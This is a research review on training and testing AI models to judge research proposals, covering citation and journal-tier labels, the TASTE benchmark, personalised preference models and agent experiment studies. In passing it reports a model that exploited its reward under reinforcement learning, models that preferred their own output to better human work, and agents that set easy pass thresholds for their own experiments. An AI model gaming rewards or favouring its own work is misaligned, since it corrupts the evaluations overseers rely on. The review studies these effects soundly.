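The findings may not contradict each other, because Tong and colleagues did not report a version trained to answer directly. They showed that a model that reasons first can improve, and the same was probably true for journal tiers, where the model that reasoned first still beat the average prompted model. A model trained to answer directly might have done even better on citations.

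If reasoning does help with citations, the amount of data is one possible explanation. A model trained to answer directly is given the right answer for every example, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning has to find the answer itself and learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning may therefore need many more examples, and Tong and colleagues had about 160 times as many as Gong and colleagues.

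The task could matter too. A model can find the better of two papers by reasoning, but it cannot work out from general principles where a group of experts drew the line between "strong" and "fair" journals. Prompted models were much better at comparing two management pitches than at assigning tiers. But the task cannot be the whole explanation, because Mule and colleagues also used pairs and still got better results from direct answers.

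The labels might also differ in how easily people can explain them. "Many researchers will use this tool" is a good reason to expect citations, but it may be harder to say why an idea suits a top management journal.

Finally, the training methods differed. Gong and colleagues gave their model a hint, written with knowledge of the correct tier, when it got fewer than a fifth of its attempts at a pitch right. The model may have learned to depend on these hints, which it didn't have in the test. Its accuracy was close to that of direct fine-tuning when its argument and final answer agreed, but collapsed when they didn't. This looks at least partly like a training problem that a better set-up could fix. Pure reinforcement learning also led Mule and colleagues' model to exploit the reward and leave its reasoning incomplete, so they first fine-tuned it on examples of good reasoning.

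ReviewGuard provides some evidence for having the model reason first, if writing a review counts as reasoning. With the same starting model and citation data, reinforcement learning reached a rank correlation of 0.776, compared with 0.721 for training the model to predict citations and 0.738 for training it to rank pairs of papers. But this comparison can't settle the question, because changing the number of reviews per paper made a bigger difference than changing the training method.

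The cheapest useful experiment would be to fine-tune the model behind Scientific Judge on the same 720,341 pairs, but to answer directly instead of reasoning in writing first. A developer could then repeat both methods on random samples of about 4,500 and 50,000 pairs. If answering directly did better at every size, written reasoning would not be the cause of the model's success. If written reasoning did better only with the full set, the amount of data would be the likely explanation.

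Separating the effect of the label from that of the task would take a larger experiment. Management articles from 2015 to 2020 have both a journal tier and several years of citations, so the same pitches could carry either label. The developer would train models to predict each label, both as a choice between two pitches and as a choice among four classes, with and without written reasoning. Each of these eight combinations would need several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance. If reasoning helped with citations but not with tiers when the pitches and task were the same, the difference would come from the labels.

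## Taste: learning where qualified researchers differ

Editorial decisions and citation counts both pool many people's choices into one label. This works well if those people disagree only because some of them make mistakes, but if they differ in taste, pooling discards information that a laboratory might want.

Suppose the ward-lighting team had also considered studying the mechanism by which light affects sleep. Half of the researchers in the field strongly prefer the ward study, because it is cheap and could change hospital practice. The other half strongly prefer the mechanism study. Each project wins half the time in their pooled choices, so a reward model learns to give the two projects equal scores. It would learn the same thing if every researcher had been indifferent and tossed a coin.

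### Shared standard or personal preference

The philosopher David Hume discussed both possibilities in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), reprinted in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*. He first gave the case against any standard: "All sentiment is right, because sentiment has a reference to nothing beyond itself." On this view, a person who enjoys a poem cannot be mistaken about enjoying it, though they can be mistaken about a fact.

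Hume replied that some critics are better than others, and that the joint verdict of the good ones is the standard. Good critics have sound sense, notice fine details, have practised and compared many works, and have put aside their prejudices. Tong and colleagues cite this argument to justify training on citations, which they treat as the verdict of the research community. But Hume meant the verdict of qualified judges, and anyone who publishes can cite a paper. A panel of experienced editors is closer to what Hume meant, though someone still has to choose the panel without already knowing which research is good.

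Hume also accepted that some differences in taste are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong either time. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* argues that the judges' joint verdict is a standard because it includes these differences, not because the judges agree.

In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), the philosopher Carole Lee makes a related argument about reviewers. People who measure reviewers' agreement usually assume that each paper has one hidden level of quality, as the Bradley–Terry model does. On that assumption, reviewers' low agreement means they judge badly. Lee cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.17 for originality in Australian grant applications and 0.12 for significance in educational psychology, compared with about 0.6 for marking essays and 0.2 for interpreting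 inkblots. The figures for research methods were 0.15 and 0.23 respectively, so reviewers also disagree about criteria that sound less like matters of taste.

Lamont's panellists gave the same criteria different meanings depending on their discipline. Lee, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, argues that this can happen within a discipline too. Two reviewers may both value novelty, but one looks for a new method and the other for a new result. Lee cites a study of more than 400 reviews, which found that two reviewers of the same paper rarely commented on the same points, even to disagree. Lee concludes only that nobody knows how much of the disagreement is reasonable, not that peer review works well. In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (2015), Lee adds that reviewers have to combine their opinions on several criteria into one overall verdict, which gives them another chance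 to differ.

If taste is a shared standard, a developer should find the best judges, average their scores and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) takes this approach by comparing AI judges with the average ranking of a human panel. The AI judges agreed with the panel less than individual reviewers did, and some came close to the panel's average scores but ranked the proposals differently.

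If taste is individual, the developer should record who gave each label and fit a separate model, or at least separate weights, for each person. Averaging more people's labels would make them more stable without making them right for any one person. The better approach depends on what researchers disagree about.

### How TASTE collected its labels

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark offers some of the best evidence on this. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that human researchers had written for AI safety projects. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have led to these proposals, added some more, and kept 45 in total. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and a mostly automated selection process kept three per question, leaving 135.

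Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as a full-time safety researcher's). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For every five questions, the researchers spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion.

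The two pairs did not discuss the proposals with each other, so each could serve as a check on the other. This matters because grant reviewers who confer tend to end up agreeing with their own panel but not with other panels. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal when comparing two on the same question. Chance agreement would be 50%.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
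|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only confident judgements. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement. It raised agreement among confident judgements by nine points, but with only about 60 comparisons after discussion, that increase could be due to chance.

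If the rise is real, it probably came from what the partners told each other, because averaging their original scores gave only 57% agreement. Discussion may have helped researchers mainly by showing them which of their opinions to trust. Before discussion, their strong-confidence judgements were 10 points more reliable than their medium-confidence ones, and afterwards the difference was 26 points.

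Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores helped more. Among confident judgements after discussion, it raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question, though this result rests on only 18 comparisons. For proposals on different questions, agreement rose from 64% to 79%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in these pairs, so the team compared each preference with scores from two people, one for each proposal.

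The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the same researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both after discussion. The team limited each proposal to ten pairs because one had appeared in 40 of the original 166 pairs. It estimates that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. A stricter comparison, using only people who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs, according to the summary by Baig and colleagues.

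The 135 proposals form 9,045 possible pairs, so the benchmark keeps about 1% of them. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, including one who supplied 38, and four supplied none. If confident researchers have different tastes from hesitant ones, filtering by confidence favours the confident researchers' tastes as well as removing noise. On 16 of the proposal pairs, most of the judgements from the other discussion pair went against the label, so a model that agrees with that majority is marked wrong.

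### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Anthropic's Fable 5 model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
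| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far a proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text, unclear questions and ignorance of earlier work add up to 37%. A conversation can settle most of these disagreements. Hume thought that in science "an explanation of the terms commonly ends the controversy", and this is probably true of many of them.

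Another 23% were about facts that nobody knew yet. When two researchers expect opposite results from an experiment, they may have to run it to find out who is right. Predicting such results is the part of taste that later evidence can check. A developer could save the predictions along with the preferences and give more weight to the people whose predictions come true.

The 21% of disagreements that were about weights are the most likely to be legitimate differences. In one discussion, one researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty. Each understood the other's reasons, but they still had different first choices afterwards. Averaging their scores into one label would treat this disagreement like one caused by misreading.

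These shares are rough because a model assigned each disagreement a single main cause, and because people may give a factual reason for a preference that has more to do with values. Even so, neither view of taste seems to be enough by itself. Many disagreements were mistakes that better procedures could remove, but a substantial minority were not.

### How AI models compared

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released up to July 2026. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%, and the lowest score was 41%. Each figure could be off by about ten points, so most of the models were not clearly better than guessing. The comparison with the researchers' 77% is a little unfair, because only the researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner.

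Part of the models' difficulty was that they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told both models and researchers not to focus on this. When Fable 5 could see the question, it was right on 69% of pairs of proposals from different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

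The models also seemed to weigh the criteria differently from the researchers. The team had the models compare the proposals in each pair separately on importance, tractability and novelty. Fable 5's judgements of importance correlated at 0.75 with its own choices but only 0.23 with the researchers'. Its judgements of novelty correlated at 0.12 with its own choices and 0.36 with the researchers'. It could apparently recognise much of the novelty that these researchers valued, but gave it little weight.

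Showing the models some of the researchers' earlier scores and comments did not reliably help. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about a researcher, such as which techniques that person liked. Learning someone's taste from examples therefore seems to need more structure than a long prompt provides.

### Adapting shared scores to one researcher

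Fan and colleagues separate a proposal's scores from the weights that a person puts on them. Their method has three stages, and they train the first two with a procedure called Privileged Hindsight Distillation.

In the first stage, GPT-5.5 scores a proposal from 0 to 3 on each of six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It uses only the proposal and the literature available at the time. The scores are the same for every researcher.

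During training, a "teacher" model has the benefit of hindsight: it also reads the finished paper and evidence of how other researchers received it. It works out why the first model scored some proposals wrongly and rewrites the scoring instructions. For example, the first model often gave full marks for novelty to new arrangements of known methods, so the teacher reserved full marks for work that introduces a new basic component. An automatic check rejects instructions that reveal what happened to a particular proposal, and the rest are kept only if they make scoring more accurate on proposals held back for validation. On the final test, the average error fell from 0.216 to 0.183 points.

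The second stage learns how much weight a typical researcher gives each criterion. The third adjusts those weights for one person, without using any hindsight. Both use the same formula to compare proposals A and B:

U = w · x + Σ αᵣφᵣ

Here x is the list of six differences between A's scores and B's, and w is the list of weights. Each φᵣ is how strongly a conditional rule applies to A minus how strongly it applies to B, and αᵣ is that rule's weight. If U is positive, the model predicts that the person prefers A. The logistic function turns U into a probability, as it does with score differences in the Bradley–Terry model.

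In an invented example, A scores 3 for generality and 1 for novelty, B scores 1 and 3, and their other scores are equal. One researcher gives generality a weight of 0.8 and novelty 0.3, so U is 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 1.0, and the chance of preferring A is 73%. Another gives generality 0.3 and novelty 0.8, so U is −1.0 and the chance is 27%. The two researchers agree on every score but choose differently because their weights differ. Averaging their weights gives a U of zero, which predicts a 50% chance that each prefers A, even though both have a clear preference.

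The rules cover preferences that depend on circumstances. If the second researcher gives an extra 1.5 points to any proposal that includes a plan for a proof, and only A has one, U rises to 0.5, so that researcher will probably choose A despite caring more about novelty.

Fan and colleagues learned the typical weights from pairs labelled by a panel of three language models, which also read the later evidence. The method's "population" is therefore an AI estimate of what the field prefers, not a survey of researchers. For the personal stage, seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals. The method learned from 15 of each person's comparisons and predicted the other ten. By default, it kept a personal rule only if the rule corrected at least one error on the 15 and caused no new ones.

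The table gives the share of test comparisons that each method predicted correctly with the proposals in either order. Comparisons count for more when the researcher was more confident about them.

| Method | Accuracy for the seven researchers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |
| Best competing method | 0.642 |
| Population weights and rules only | 0.680 |
| Adding personal weights | 0.679 |
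| Adding personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

The first row understates how much GPT-5.5 learned, because a prompted model can lose points by changing its answer when the order changes, and the formula cannot. The comparison among the last three rows is more important. Personal adaptation added 0.013 to accuracy, or about one of the 70 test comparisons, so nearly all the accuracy came from preferences the researchers shared. Adaptation helped the smaller GPT-5.4-mini more, raising its accuracy from 0.538 to 0.613, perhaps because the shared part was worse to begin with.

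Fan and colleagues also examine two researchers who judged the same ten test pairs and disagreed on five. For example, one chose a proposal on differential equations over one on a problem in quantum physics, and the other did the reverse. The population model could not predict both researchers' choices correctly on any of those five pairs. Personal weights predicted both correctly on one pair, and weights with rules did so on three.

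With personal adaptation, accuracy for the first researcher rose from four to eight of the ten pairs, while accuracy for the second fell from seven to six, so the combined score rose from 11 to 14 out of 20. A perfect shared model would have scored 15, by matching both researchers on the five pairs where they agreed and one of them on each of the other five. Even for two people who often disagreed, better shared judgement could therefore have helped as much as personal adaptation did.

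Other evidence suggests that much of taste is shared. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings predicted another's preferences about 75% of the time, compared with 77% and 80% for models trained on the person's own ratings. But these studies cover very few people. Fan and colleagues also built their proposals from published papers, some well known. Researchers who recognised one may have remembered how the work turned out, which would make their choices more alike.

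The shared part does not have to come from an AI panel. When Fan and colleagues started from the citation-trained judge that Tong and colleagues had released, the same personal adaptation reached 0.644, which is lower than 0.693 but similar to the best competing method. A judge trained on editorial records could also be a starting point.

### Collected labels and editorial records

TASTE's labels took 90 researcher-hours, with four researchers working on each of 45 questions for an average of half an hour each. That is about one hour for each of the 92 pairs. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would take one person about five years of full-time work.

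| | TASTE | Editorial records |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About one researcher-hour per final pair | Cleaning and permissions |
| Number | 92 pairs | 13,795 acceptances and rejections at ICLR 2026 alone |
| Reliability | Other researchers agree with about 77% of labels | A second committee that accepts only one of two papers picks the same one about 85% of the time |
| Reasons | Scores, confidence, comments and recorded discussions | Reviews, replies and sometimes a summary of the decision |
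| Who judged | The same person across many proposals | Usually anonymous reviewers |
| What they judged | Proposals without results | Finished papers |

Labels collected on purpose are not necessarily more reliable. The 85% comes from NeurIPS 2021, where each committee combined several people's opinions of finished papers. Those papers probably differed more in quality than TASTE's proposals did after selection. Individual conference reviewers ranked two papers in the same order 61% of the time, and TASTE's researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. The main advantages of TASTE's labels are that they concern research nobody has done yet and that the team knows who gave each one and how confident that person was.

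Collected labels also depend on the instructions given to the labellers. Baig and colleagues gave their researchers a detailed rubric that asked them to think like mentors choosing four-month projects. Someone planning a ten-year programme might want different labels. For Gong and colleagues, an advantage of institutional records is that a model can learn from them without anyone first reducing good judgement to a rubric. But journals have their own instructions and aims, which a developer cannot change afterwards.

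A developer can apply some of TASTE's filters to existing records. Many conferences ask reviewers how confident they are, so it is easy to keep only pairs of papers in which confident reviewers scored one clearly higher than the other. This should produce better labels for a shared model. The filter also removes papers on which confident reviewers disagreed, and those are the ones to study for differences in taste.

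Review forms contain some information about those differences. If two reviewers both give a paper 3 for soundness and 2 for contribution, but one rates it 4 overall and the other 6, they may weigh those qualities differently. A developer could use thousands of reviews to estimate how widely such weights vary, even without knowing who wrote each review. The estimate would be imperfect, because a reviewer's overall impression can influence the separate scores.

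Learning one reviewer's weights requires linking that person's reviews across papers. Public records usually hide these links, but conferences and publishers have them. A reviewer who has scored six papers has implicitly compared 15 pairs, ties aside. Fan and colleagues used the same number of comparisons for each person, though six scores hold less information than 15 separate choices. A conference would need reviewers' consent to use their linked reviews, because a model of someone's taste could help an author guess who wrote an anonymous review.

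## Testing whether a model has learned judgement

A judge model can predict editorial decisions well by recognising famous names, popular topics or polished writing, and its overall accuracy doesn't show which of these it relies on. A developer can find out by removing one shortcut at a time and checking whether accuracy drops. Most of these tests need only existing papers. The most expensive one requires carrying out the research and looking at the results.

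### Tests on existing papers

A test of judgement starts with the score of a program that never reads the papers, such as one that always answers "reject". A judge model that scores no higher has shown no judgement. When the task is to pick the better of two items, the equivalent program always picks the first, which should score 50%. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* that always picking the first scored 95.6% on their first 250 pairs of good and bad designs, such as posters and book covers, because the better item nearly always came first. A rule that looked for a revealing word in the file names scored 91.2%. Once someone has noticed these problems, shuffling the order and renaming the files fixes them.

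The developer then tests the model on papers that appeared after its training data ended. If it is less accurate on these than on older papers, it may have memorized which older papers became famous. But the newer papers could also be harder to judge, or the field's standards may have changed. To help separate these explanations, the developer can run the same test on an older model whose training data ended before either set of papers appeared. That model cannot have memorized any of them, so a similar drop in its accuracy would suggest that memorization is not the cause.

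The developer can also test whether the model relies on reputation, by deleting the authors' names and every sign of the journal and checking whether accuracy falls. To test for style, the developer can have a language model polish only the weaker paper in each pair, without changing its content. If the model being tested now prefers the weaker paper, it was responding to the writing.

Matching the papers in each pair by topic tests whether the model can do more than recognise popular subjects. A model whose accuracy falls to 50% on matched pairs would not help a laboratory choose between two sleep studies. The citation-trained judge kept most of its improvement on pairs with similar topics, but the models trained on publication tiers have not been tested in an equivalent way.

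The developer also needs to know how often qualified people agree about the same pairs. If they agree on 77% and the model matches them on 60%, it has missed much of their shared judgement. If they agree on only 52%, a low score is weak evidence of poor judgement, because the labels are mostly noise. Complete agreement is also a problem, because the pairs are then too easy to distinguish a good judge from an excellent one. The three experts recruited by Wu and colleagues agreed on every brand, book and technology pair, and all five AI models tested scored 100% on them.

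Another test is to try the model in a different field. A model that fails there, as the management models did, has probably learned local conventions. That may not matter to a laboratory that works only in the original field. But it is a reason for caution if the laboratory wants to score proposals from AI agents, which may look quite different from the papers in the training data.

### How much a score can show

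Small tests leave a lot of room for luck. In August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs in the TASTE benchmark. The standard error of such a score is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.051

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, or about 10 percentage points. The model's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 50%, which is guessing, to 70%. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take about 1,000 pairs. Many of the 92 pairs also share a proposal, so they hold less information than 92 separate ones, and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

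A score can also mislead if good papers are more common in the test than in practice. Suppose a model flags 63% of top papers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table shows the results for 2,000 papers.

| | One paper in four is a top paper | One paper in twenty is a top paper |
|---|---|---|
| Top papers | 500 | 100 |
| Top papers flagged | 315 | 63 |
| Other papers flagged | 150 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 25% |
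| Accuracy on all papers | 83% | 89% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anything | 75% | 95% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but in the second, three out of four flags are wrong. Its overall accuracy is higher there, yet still lower than that of a program that never flags anything and so never finds a top paper. That comparison understates the model's usefulness, because a paper it flags is five times as likely to be a top paper as one picked at random. The tests of publication-tier models resemble the first column.

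### Ideas before and after the research

A model can pass all of these tests just by matching reviewers' opinions, without being able to tell which research will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how far reviewers' opinions of an idea can differ from how well it works. In their earlier study, experts and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each proposed new ways to prompt language models, and reviewers had rated the AI's ideas higher.

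For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
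|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be luck.

One reason for the fall is that the first reviewers tended to assume the methods would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Reviewers of the finished projects could see that some methods barely beat a simple prompt or needed too much computing power. The AI was also worse at planning affordable studies. For six of its ideas, the researchers replaced human raters with automatic scoring, mainly to save time and money. Leaving out those six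 does not change the conclusion.

On most measures, an idea's score before the research correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. A judge model could therefore match reviewers' opinions of proposals perfectly and still be poor at picking projects. A model trained on journal decisions could have the same problem, because it would have to guess a proposal's results. The gap may be larger or smaller today, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and the study covered only prompting methods.

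### Agents that ranked their own experiments

Researchers spent more than 4,000 hours carrying out 43 projects. For *rTaste*, AI agents ran the experiments instead, for a few dollars each. The study ran from 6 to 8 October 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, it proposed five small experiments working alone and another five as a team of several copies of itself. It ranked each set and estimated the chance that each result would pass a threshold it had chosen.

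Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and got results from 412. Three AI auditors (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) ranked the experiments in each set by research value.

The experiment an agent ranked first was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the agents' ranking was only 3 percentage points better than taking the experiment the agent wrote down first, with a 95% interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better. The agents may have tended to write their best idea first, in which case the order already reflected some judgement, but there is no good evidence that ranking the experiments afterwards added anything.

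The agents' forecasts were somewhat better than a simple baseline. *rTaste* measures them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the result passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails, so lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for the baseline, which gave every experiment the pass rate from the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments.

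Whether an experiment passed its threshold would be a poor training label. The agents set the thresholds themselves, so a judge trained on these outcomes would learn to prefer easy tests. In one case, four sets included a test of the same hypothesis, and the evidence supported it each time. Three of the tests required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth required eight and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter thresholds, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

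The study had no human judges, and two of the three auditors were models that also proposed experiments. The auditors ranked obvious follow-ups higher, as the agents tended to do, so some of the 38% may come from preferences the models share.

### Choosing experiments towards a fixed goal

Models do much better when someone else sets the goal and they can measure their progress. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, so the tested model's programming ability had little effect on its score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI.

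Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. The main measure was

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, which is impressive against the best of several experts. Each of the model's attempts cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's.

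The tasks cover only part of taste, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and the model could check its score after each experiment. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also never attempted this harder version, so the 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them.

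The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or just noise. The best experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified introduced a basic component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so these tasks mainly reward choosing and adapting known methods well.

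A measurable goal may not be enough for a model to succeed when reaching it takes a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in October 2026, achieving 15% of the human method's improvement.

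### Comparing proposals with what researchers published next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026, so no proposal had to be carried out. The study used six models, none of which was among the strongest available when it appeared in November 2026: Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon.

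One measure was the overlap in references. If a proposal and a paper each cite 30 works and have ten in common, they cite 50 different works between them, so the overlap is 10/50, or 20%. The other measure compared five parts of each idea (the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan) and gave rare matches more weight. In machine learning systems, for example, 43% of the 2026 papers shared a motivation with a similar paper but only 4% shared an approach, so a match on approach counted nearly four times as much.

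Two good papers seldom have the same idea, so Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with each other and treated the result as the human level. The models averaged about 26% of that level for references and 18% for ideas. The models found the problems people were working on much more often than the approaches people took. The two models that finished training before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four later ones, so any 2026 papers the later models saw in training gave them no obvious advantage.

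However, proposals that resemble later papers can still be poor. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the largest number of human ideas, but reviewers who did not know the source rated them 22.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 46.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals and 49.5 for the human papers. Perhaps Llama's proposals were vague enough to resemble many papers.

A model with better taste than the field would also do badly on this measure, because it would propose good projects that nobody had pursued. Zhong and colleagues looked for such projects among the proposals that matched no human paper. They concluded that these proposals were weaker rather than overlooked, because reviewers rated their chance of success at 46.6 out of 100, compared with 54.2 for proposals that did match a paper. That conclusion is reasonable but not conclusively shown, since reviewers recognised 86% of the AI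 proposals as AI-written and were predicting success rather than observing it. The 2026 papers, by contrast, described work that people had already completed.

### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best experts on TasteVal, but none of the models tested on TASTE in August 2026 agreed with researchers on more than 60% of pairs. Progress between models cannot fully explain this difference, because Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the experts on four TasteVal tasks but was right on only 51% of TASTE's pairs.

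Feedback is probably the most important difference. Suppose the ward-lighting team asks an agent to help patients sleep longer. The agent can try dimmer lights, earlier dimming and quieter alarms, measure how long patients sleep, and drop whatever fails. A bad guess wastes one experiment. If the team asks whether to study sleep or hospital infections, the agent has to answer without a measurement like that, and its answer could commit the team to a topic for years.

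TasteVal also removes disagreements about what matters, because everyone working on a task is trying to raise the same score. On TASTE, a model that predicts results well can still lose points by weighing novelty and importance differently from the researchers. Noisy labels also limit agreement scores, but they don't limit how efficiently a model can use its experiments.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work include some of this less measurable judgement. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% in November and Claude Fable 5.2 scored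 17 points higher, but none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work.

A model's preference for its own proposals matters when the same model writes and judges proposals. A developer can test for this preference by mixing the model's proposals with human ones that experts rate clearly higher, hiding who wrote each one, and counting how often the model chooses its own.

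None of these studies tested a judge model trained on editorial records, but some of their data would make such a test easy to run. The 415 experiments from *rTaste* are public. A trained judge could read the five descriptions in each set and choose one, and its choices should beat both a random pick and the experiment the agent wrote first. Ideally, human researchers would rate the results, so that the judge does not get credit for sharing the AI auditors' preferences.

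Si and colleagues have also released their data, which include human ratings of the ideas from before and after the research was done. A developer could check whether a trained judge predicts the later ratings better than the original reviewers did. With only 43 ideas, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings could be off by about 0.3 in either direction, so the test would detect only a large improvement.

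## Using the model to filter, advise or reward

How accurate a judge model needs to be depends on what it is used for. Suppose it has learned from editors to undervalue cheap, practical studies like the one on ward lighting. A laboratory that uses it to filter proposals will drop a few good studies and probably never find out. If the model only gives advice, the team can read its criticism and ignore it. If it supplies the reward for training another model, that second model will gradually stop proposing such studies, and nobody will have the chance to choose one.

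### Choosing which experiments to run

When a filter picks a bad experiment, the laboratory wastes one run and sees the poor result, but it doesn't find out when the filter drops a good one, because that experiment is never run. The laboratory can estimate how often this happens by running a random sample of the dropped experiments, though a small sample gives only a rough estimate. Even if 20 dropped experiments all turn out badly, up to about 14% of the rest could still be good, since at that rate a sample of 20 would contain no good experiments about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

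Such losses matter less when an agent can quickly propose something else. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter inside an AI agent that worked on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one H200 chip for each. The agent normally writes a new version of its program, runs it, and builds on the best version so far. With the filter, it wrote 15 versions at each step. A judge model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner.

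The judge was Qwen3.6-27B, the same language model that wrote the programs. It had no special training for the job, on editorial records or anything else. It read the competing programs, earlier programs and the earlier programs' scores. In a second set-up it also read the results of small trial runs lasting up to five minutes, and the time these took counted towards the 24 hours. In the table, a score of 0 is the worst result of any agent on a task, and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out.

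| How the agent chose among the 15 versions | Average score after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| The judge read them | 0.711 |
| The judge read them and the results of small trial runs | 0.729 |
| It ran all 15 and kept the best | 0.748 |

The last row is a ceiling, because it leaves out the time spent on the 14 losing versions. Reading alone closed about 42% of the gap between random choice and that ceiling, and adding trial runs closed about 70%. Both filters reached the random chooser's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. But the improvement was not large compared with the variation between runs. A run with either filter beat a run without one 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals started just above 50%.

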